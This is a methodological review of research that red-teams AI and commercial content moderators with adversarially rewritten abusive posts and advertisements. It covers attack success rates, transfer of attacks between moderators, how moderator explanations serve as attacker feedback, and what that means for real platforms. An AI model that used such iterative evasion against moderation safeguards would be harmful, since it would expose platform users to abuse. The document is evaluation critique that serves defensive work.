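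A low success rate cannot show that a moderator is robust, because the generator may have been weak or unwilling, or may have stopped too soon. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives an example of the effect of stopping too soon, using a model that ranks search results. Protective training seemed to reduce attackers' success much more when their search budget was small than when it was large. A low rate is stronger evidence of robustness if the same generator, with the same effort, has beaten similar moderators.

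### Texts tried on another moderator

If strategies work only on the moderator used to develop them, they are weaker evidence about moderators in general. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final texts developed against each of three moderators and submitted them unchanged to the other two.

| Developed against | Tested on | Success rate | Direct miss rate of the tested moderator | Its rate after its own twelve rounds |
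|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.4% | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9% | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5% | 36.2% | 73.2% |

The transferred texts did 14 to 21 points better than the original posts, which is roughly 40% to 50% of the rise from the full loop. The comparison is approximate because the direct rates come from all 5,002 posts. Still, a substantial part of the rise doesn't depend on feedback from the moderator being tested.

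Jian and colleagues also report "transfer ratios" of 65.7% to 73.2%. Each ratio is the success rate on the second moderator divided by the rate on the first. It is not the share of texts that got past the first moderator and also got past the second, because the second may pass some texts that the first blocked.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat direct and transferred attacks as different conditions, so the success rates of the two estimate different things. CITA's attacks are transferred, since its generator learned from a stand-in moderator. Its texts raised the miss rates of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini by 16 to 21 points over the public posts, a rise similar to that for transferred texts in EvoHarmBench. The models, posts and denominators differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But the gap between the 15-point rise in one test and the 42-point rise in the other narrows when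 neither generator gets feedback from its target.

### Reasons as feedback

Jian and colleagues say that their loop closely mimics how real users adapt to moderation, but their generator also receives the moderator's reasons, which most users probably never see. The paper does not test a version in which the generator receives only the label, so it cannot show how much the reasons add to the success rate.

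The reasons a moderator gives for blocking posts may even distort the comparison between moderators. Suppose two moderators block exactly the same posts, but one identifies the phrase that led to each block and the other only labels the post abusive. The generator gets more information from the first and could end up with a higher success rate against it, although the two moderators would do equally well on a platform that kept the reasons private.

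Jian and colleagues argue from the transfer results that feedback from the moderator is not the only cause of the weaknesses they found. The results support this claim, but they do not show what a user who sees only "blocked" could achieve, because the reasons another moderator gave helped to shape the strategies behind the transferred texts.

### Choosing and scoring on the same posts

Because EvoHarmBench chooses and scores its strategies on the same posts, luck can raise the final success rate. In an invented example, a cluster has 20 posts and 13 strategies, one from the first attempt and one from each of twelve revisions, and every strategy really works 70% of the time. The best-scoring strategy would average about 86% on those 20 posts but only 70% on new ones.

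This example exaggerates the problem, because EvoHarmBench's strategies differ in quality and later ones build on earlier ones. Some of the luck would also disappear if the generator wrote the final texts from scratch. Jian and colleagues reply that a score averaged over a cluster is less sensitive to one lucky rewrite. Averaging helps, but 20 posts still leave plenty of room for chance. Similar results from repeated runs do not rule out the role of luck, since selection could inflate all of them by about the same amount.

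In a related experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used one model to pick the most promising of many chatbot replies and another to judge that reply. The success rate was only slightly lower than when one model did both. However, the two models had the same kind of training, so they probably shared many errors.

EvoHarmBench's ranking of moderators is fairly safe from this problem, because all of them faced the same posts for the same number of rounds. The 42-point rise is more exposed, because it is measured against the direct miss rate, which involves no selection. The transfer results provide a partial check, since the second moderator's labels played no part in choosing the strategies and its miss rate still rose by at least 14 points. But the judge's ratings of the same posts did help choose the strategies, so the check does not remove luck in those ratings.

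### Instructions that favour passing

Jian and colleagues told their moderators to pass a post "when evidence is insufficient". The instructions required clear evidence of aggression for abuse and an explicit contact path for advertising. The stated aim was to avoid blocking ordinary users, but the test includes no harmless posts, so it cannot show whether the leniency served that aim.

Jian and colleagues point out that leniency alone cannot explain the gap between original and rewritten posts, but it can change the size of that gap. Suppose a moderator is 95% sure that an original post breaks the rules and 70% sure that the rewritten version does. If it blocks any post that is more likely than not to break the rules, it blocks both. If it has to be 80% sure, it blocks only the original, so a gap appears even though both posts are held to the same threshold.

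The judge received the same category rules as the moderator, but it also saw the original post, so it can have enough evidence to find a violation when the moderator does not. If a rewritten advertisement hides its contact details well enough, the moderator may be following its instructions exactly when it passes the post, but the test still records a failure.

Smaller changes to instructions can also affect results. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models as moderators before and after swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, the swap raised the miss rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 6% to 46% and lowered its false alarm rate from 26% to 4%. Rewording the policy changed that model's results very little, but it cut the false alarm rate of Llama-3.1-8B on another benchmark from 97% to 49%. These are small, older models, so the large moderators in EvoHarmBench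 may be less sensitive to such changes. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that changes in format can also alter decisions on particular texts even when overall performance looks the same. Testers could repeat a sample with a few versions of the instructions and report the range of results.

For classifiers, the equivalent choice is the threshold. HateBench's original paper did not state its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues had to reconstruct them from the released scores. They then chose new thresholds that gave the best overall balance between misses and false alarms. With these, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 others. This excess of false alarms did not appear with the original thresholds. Kang and colleagues do not report the thresholds they used for Tencent and Baidu, so it is hard to tell how much of those services' high miss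 rates is due to their settings.

Differences in instructions also make EvoHarmBench's fine-tuning result harder to interpret. Jian and colleagues trained the three small models to answer a short, general question with "yes" or "no". In the test, the models received longer rules for each category and had to give a reason and then a numeric verdict. They did not improve. Jian and colleagues conclude that ordinary platform posts are poor preparation for an adaptive attacker, which may be right, but the training may also have failed to carry over to different instructions. Running the direct test on the fine-tuned models, once with each set of instructions, would help distinguish these explanations.

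## Whether the results hold for moderation in use

Most of the tests described so far submit a text to one moderator and record its label. On a platform, that label is usually an early step in a longer process. What users see also depends on how much harmful text people post and how far it spreads.

### What happens after the label

Hartmann and colleagues explain that a platform can have people make every decision with the software's score as a guide, or have them review only the texts near the threshold. Jigsaw advises Perspective's customers against full automation. A text that scores just below the threshold counts as a miss in a test, but a platform that has people review borderline cases might still remove it.

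User reports also catch some of what the software misses. The platforms in EvoHarmBench removed the original posts that their moderation had missed, but only after users reported them. Jian and colleagues deleted the timestamps when they anonymised the posts, so their data cannot show how many people might have read each post before it was removed.

They also deleted the user handles, so no moderator in the test could use an account's history. A platform can detect that one account has posted the same gambling advertisement twenty times in slightly different words, even if each version looks harmless. Account history probably helps more against spam and fraud than against a single sarcastic insult, though a persistent spammer can open new accounts.

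User reports may miss the same texts that the moderation software misses. Suppose people post 1,000 implied insults and the software passes 700, an attack success rate (ASR) of 70%. If users report half of those and the platform removes them, 350 stay up. But an insult subtle enough to get past the software may also get past readers, or seem too ambiguous to report. If users report only a tenth of the 700, then 630 stay up, though the ASR is still 70%.

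### From a miss rate to what users see

A rough formula for exposure is

harmful views = harmful posts × share missed × average views per missed post

The table applies it to two invented forums.

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful posts | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share the moderator misses | 70% | 20% |
| Harmful posts missed | 700 | 4,000 |
| Average views per missed post | 10 | 50 |
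| Harmful views per day | 7,000 | 200,000 |

Forum B's moderator has a much lower miss rate, but the forum has almost 29 times as many views of harmful text. A generated test estimates only the share of harmful text that a moderator misses, and only for the kind of text in the test.

How much that share matters depends on how many people write such text. The moderators in CITA missed, on average, 54.35% of ordinary toxic posts and 69.48% of the generated ones. If one toxic post in a hundred were as hard to catch as CITA's generated ones, the overall miss rate would rise only to 54.50%. If half were, it would rise to 61.9%.

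Nobody has measured where real platforms fall between these cases, but automation can change the mix quickly. Shen and colleagues describe bots running on GPT-4chan, a language model trained on a 4chan board notorious for hate speech. The bots made 15,000 posts in one day, around a tenth of that day's total. The board is an extreme case, and the posts were not written to get past a moderator.

### Tests with no harmless text

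A test made only of harmful text can rank a moderator that blocks everything above a useful one, because blocking everything gives an ASR of zero. For example, if researchers test 600 harmful texts and leave out 600 harmless ones they also have, the results won't show that this moderator would block all the harmless texts too.

| | Harmful texts passed | ASR | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
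| Blocks everything | 0 of 600 | 0% | 600 of 600 |
| Makes some distinctions | 120 of 600 | 20% | 30 of 600 |

Neither CITA's attack test nor EvoHarmBench includes harmless text, and Jian and colleagues say that readers should not treat EvoHarmBench as a balanced benchmark.

Hartmann and colleagues' audit shows that this matters for real products. The table gives both error rates on Civil Comments and HateXplain, two collections of mostly explicit hate.

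| Service | Civil Comments: hate missed | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 20.6% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |

Google's service missed the least hate in both collections but flagged more harmless text than any other service. A test without harmless text would have ranked it first. On Civil Comments, Amazon's service missed 6 percentage points more of the hate but wrongly flagged 51 points less of the harmless text, a trade-off most platforms would probably prefer.

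The problem was worse for some groups. The audit's sample of ToxiGen had 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service labelled 385 of the 400 toxic. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the harmless statements and at least 185 of the toxic ones. A test with only the toxic statements would have shown a miss rate of 7.5% or less.

Hartmann and colleagues read 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged, to find out why. Of those flagged by Google, 35% were descriptive statements. Of those flagged by Microsoft, 27% were neutral sentences in which the name of a group seemed to be the only trigger. Counter-speech, which challenges hateful claims, made up 6% to 9% of the texts for each service. In a separate experiment, they replaced the names of minority groups with those of majority groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Sentences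 containing "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A moderator with this fault blocks harmless posts by some of the people hate speech rules are meant to protect.

Some of the recorded errors were not mistakes by the services. The coders judged that 2% to 13% of the texts recorded as wrongly flagged were in fact hateful, depending on the service, and that 7% to 12% of a sample of texts recorded as missed were not hateful. They were unsure about many others.

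The audit's test sets also make false alarms look less common than they would be in use, because half of the texts in each set are hateful. If a platform received a million posts, 1% of them hateful, and the ToxiGen error rates applied, false alarms could come from 990,000 posts and correct detections from only 10,000.

| | Perspective | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 2,460 | 6,450 |
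| Hateful posts missed | 7,540 | 3,550 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 11,880 | 387,090 |

Google's service would catch 3,990 more hateful posts than Perspective but flag about 375,000 more harmless ones, or 94 for each extra hateful post caught. The real numbers would probably be lower, because ToxiGen's harmless statements all concern minority groups and most posts do not. But harmless posts are so numerous that even a false alarm rate of 1% can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

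### Rules that may not cover the posts

A moderator can also score badly because its rules differ from the researchers'. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the commercial services from Tencent and Baidu missed between 64% and 90% of the toxic posts in the five public datasets. The last column is the average for the five general language models, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Dataset | Tencent | Baidu | Five language models |
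|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 64.3% | 75.3% | 45.1% |
| SWSR | 80.4% | 74.7% | 42.0% |
| SCCD | 86.4% | 90.2% | 48.1% |
| CNTP | 88.7% | 88.1% | 42.7% |
| ToxiCN | 82.9% | 85.2% | 39.4% |

The services may let these posts through because their detection is weak or because much of the material never broke their rules. SWSR, for example, includes stereotypes about social groups, and a service whose rules cover only threats and slurs would be right to allow many of those.

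CITA's texts provide some evidence for the second explanation. Both services missed about 84% of even the blunt first-stage replies, so something other than implied meaning caused most of their misses. Rules that do not cover insults would produce this pattern, but so would a very high threshold.

A rough calculation suggests that the services' rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap in detection rates. Qwen3-8B caught 68.4% of the public posts, and Tencent's service caught 19.5%. If Tencent's service detected whatever its rules cover as well as Qwen3-8B does, and passed everything else, its rules would cover only 28% of the posts (19.5 ÷ 68.4). For Baidu the figure is 25%. A general moderation service is unlikely to permit almost three-quarters of the posts in five collections of abuse, though nobody has checked. A service could easily fail to recognise CNTP's altered posts even if its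 rules forbid them. The low detection rates are probably due to both what the rules permit and what the services fail to recognise.

Researchers could separate them by having professional moderators label a sample of the posts under each service's published rules. Hartmann and colleagues took a smaller step. From the categories that each service scores, they picked those that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. The definitions still did not always match, and some providers do not clearly define their categories. Kang and colleagues report no such matching for Tencent and Baidu.

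For a platform choosing a moderation service, it matters less whether the service missed an insult or its rules allow it, because users see the insult either way. The difference matters more for fixing the problem, because better training will not help if the rules allow the post.

### Real posts that had already escaped

EvoHarmBench's posts are more realistic than most test material because people wrote them and published them on working platforms. But they are all posts that moderation failed to catch, so the miss rate on them can be far from the miss rate on harmful posts in general.

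In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 10,000 harmful posts, of which 9,000 are plain and 1,000 are disguised. Its moderator misses 450 of the plain posts (5%) and 600 of the disguised ones (60%), for an overall miss rate of 10.5%. If researchers collect only disguised posts that escaped, they get at most 600 posts, and the moderator's miss rate on those posts is 100%.

The seven large models in EvoHarmBench missed an average of 38.4% of the original posts, so they caught most of what the platforms had missed. This does not show that the models are better moderators, because the dataset excludes everything the platforms' systems had already caught. Each platform's system might catch just as many of the posts that the models miss.

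The selection also leaves out some difficult posts. A post had to be clear enough for a user to report, and a language model then screened the reported posts for signs of disguise. A coded message that only its intended readers understood would probably not have entered the dataset. The posts in the dataset are harder than ordinary harmful traffic, but the hardest cases may be missing.

### Machine-written and human-written abuse

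HateBench suggests that machine-written abuse is easier to detect than human abuse when nobody has tried to disguise it, so tests that use such text may understate how much human abuse gets through. Before their evasion tests, Shen and colleagues gave six language models simple prompts about 34 identity groups and labelled the results by hand. They then compared eight detectors on these texts and on human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The table shows the scores of three detectors. Each score is an average of F1 for hateful and harmless texts, so both misses and false alarms lower it.

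| Detector | GPT-3.5's texts | GPT-4's texts | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

All eight detectors did better on GPT-3.5's texts than on the human posts. Only Perspective did worse on GPT-4's texts than on the human ones.

GPT-4's lower scores come partly from false alarms. It used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective correctly labelled 46.3% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 81.5% of GPT-3.5's.

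Becker and colleagues repeated the comparison and found a larger gap between human and machine text. Perspective scored 0.933 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.484 on the human posts. Part of the difference may come from their thresholds, which they apparently chose to get the best results on the machine-written texts.

The comparison is also weak because different people labelled the human and machine texts, and because about 91% of the hateful machine texts came from models that the researchers had jailbroken, which may have made the texts cruder. Still, two teams found that machine authorship alone does not make hate speech hard to detect. The high miss rates in CITA and EvoHarmBench therefore probably come from the effort to evade moderation, and researchers should not use them to predict how well a platform would catch machine-written abuse in general.

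The models that produce such text are changing too. When Becker and colleagues gave the same prompts to two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, neither produced any hateful text. Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts. OpenAI's current moderation service was the best detector on the new collection, but Becker and colleagues suspect that it benefited because another OpenAI model had labelled the texts.

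### Other languages and newer models

CITA and EvoHarmBench are in Chinese, while ToxiGen, HateBench and the audit of commercial services are in English. Jian and colleagues say that the disguises and platform conventions in their data may not carry over to other languages. Replacing a Chinese character with one that sounds similar, for example, has no exact equivalent in an alphabet. The results for Chinese and English might also overstate how well moderation works in languages with less training data. Becker and colleagues cite a test set for Southeast Asian languages that revealed persistent failures, especially with slang and implied hate.

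Moderation systems change faster than the research on them. Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial services in 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the moderation model that Shen and colleagues attacked. Several general models in CITA and EvoHarmBench already have newer versions. Old error rates are therefore weak evidence about a current product, but replacing a model does not necessarily remove its weaknesses. In Becker and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's old and new moderation models both scored 0.838 on HateBench's undisguised texts.

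### What platforms and regulators report

Platforms could provide the missing evidence, because they hold the posts, the moderators' decisions and the number of views. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires providers to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Common rules for these reports have applied since 1 July 2025, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). The reporting template also includes the share of decisions made with automation and the outcomes of internal appeals, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

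An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which posts it covers. If 1% of posts are harmful, a moderator that passes everything is 99% accurate. If the figure covers only posts that the platform removed, it can show how many removals were mistakes but not how many harmful posts stayed up. The DSA's public database has the same limitation, because platforms add entries only for posts they act against.

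According to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, independent experts asked Facebook in 2019 to publish precision (the share of its removals that were correct) and recall (the share of violating posts that it caught, or 100% minus the direct miss rate). Facebook already used both figures internally but did not commit to publishing them, arguing that ambiguous cases would complicate them.

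The experts also warned against treating successful appeals as the only measure of accuracy. Under the DSA, users can take disputes to independent bodies outside the courts. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. This reversal rate can be much higher than a platform's overall error rate because users mostly dispute decisions that look wrong to them. For example, if a platform makes 100,000 removals and 2,000 are mistakes, its error rate is 2%. If users dispute 100 of those removals and win 52 times, the reversal rate is 52%.

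The new format makes some comparisons easier. The European Commission's example is how many moderation decisions platforms make about cyber violence or scams. But a platform can make more decisions because it has more abuse, because it catches a larger share of it, or because it removes more harmless posts.

At the end of 2025, the British regulator Ofcom was worried both that over-moderation was keeping harmless material from children and that illegal hate speech and terrorist content persisted on social media, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. It had begun a detailed review of one platform's moderation systems. Ofcom's *Online Safety in 2025* (2025) calls for measurable improvement from services in 2026. Slaughter and May also reports that Ofcom was considering using its inspection powers to observe moderation systems remotely. Observing a live system would show how its parts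 work together, which a test of one classifier cannot show.

### A study that would link tests to live results

To find out whether attack success rates predict anything about a platform, researchers would need test results and live results for the same moderators. A platform could arrange this without publishing any generated abuse:

1. The researchers choose several moderators and give each a generated test, a fixed set of ordinary harmful posts, and a set of harmless posts that resemble harmful ones.
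2. All the moderators label the same stream of live posts in the background, while the platform's existing system continues to make the decisions.
3. Trained reviewers label a random sample of those posts under the platform's own rules. They have the surrounding discussion but not the moderators' labels.
4. The researchers calculate each moderator's live miss rate, false alarm rate and number of harmful views missed, then check which of the three test results best predicted them.

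The third step would take a lot of labor. Estimating a miss rate of around 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 harmful posts. If 1% of posts are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 38,500 randomly chosen posts to find that many.

Reviewers could save work by sampling more heavily from posts that at least one moderator had flagged, but they would still have to sample the rest. Suppose 990,000 posts went unflagged, and reviewers find 4 harmful ones in a random 2,000. The best estimate is that every moderator missed 1,980 harmful posts, but the 95% range runs from about 540 to 5,070. Much of the uncertainty would therefore be about these missed posts, which are the ones that generated tests are meant to represent.

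Background labelling cannot show how people respond when a moderator blocks them. To test this, the platform could randomly assign some communities to the moderator with the lowest ASR and others to the one that did best on ordinary posts, provided both had acceptable false alarm rates. Over several months, the researchers would compare views of harmful posts, how long those posts stayed up, wrongful removals and successful appeals. If people adapt as EvoHarmBench assumes, the moderator with the lowest ASR should gain an advantage over time. If results in the two groups stay similar, the platform would have little reason to choose moderators by ASR.
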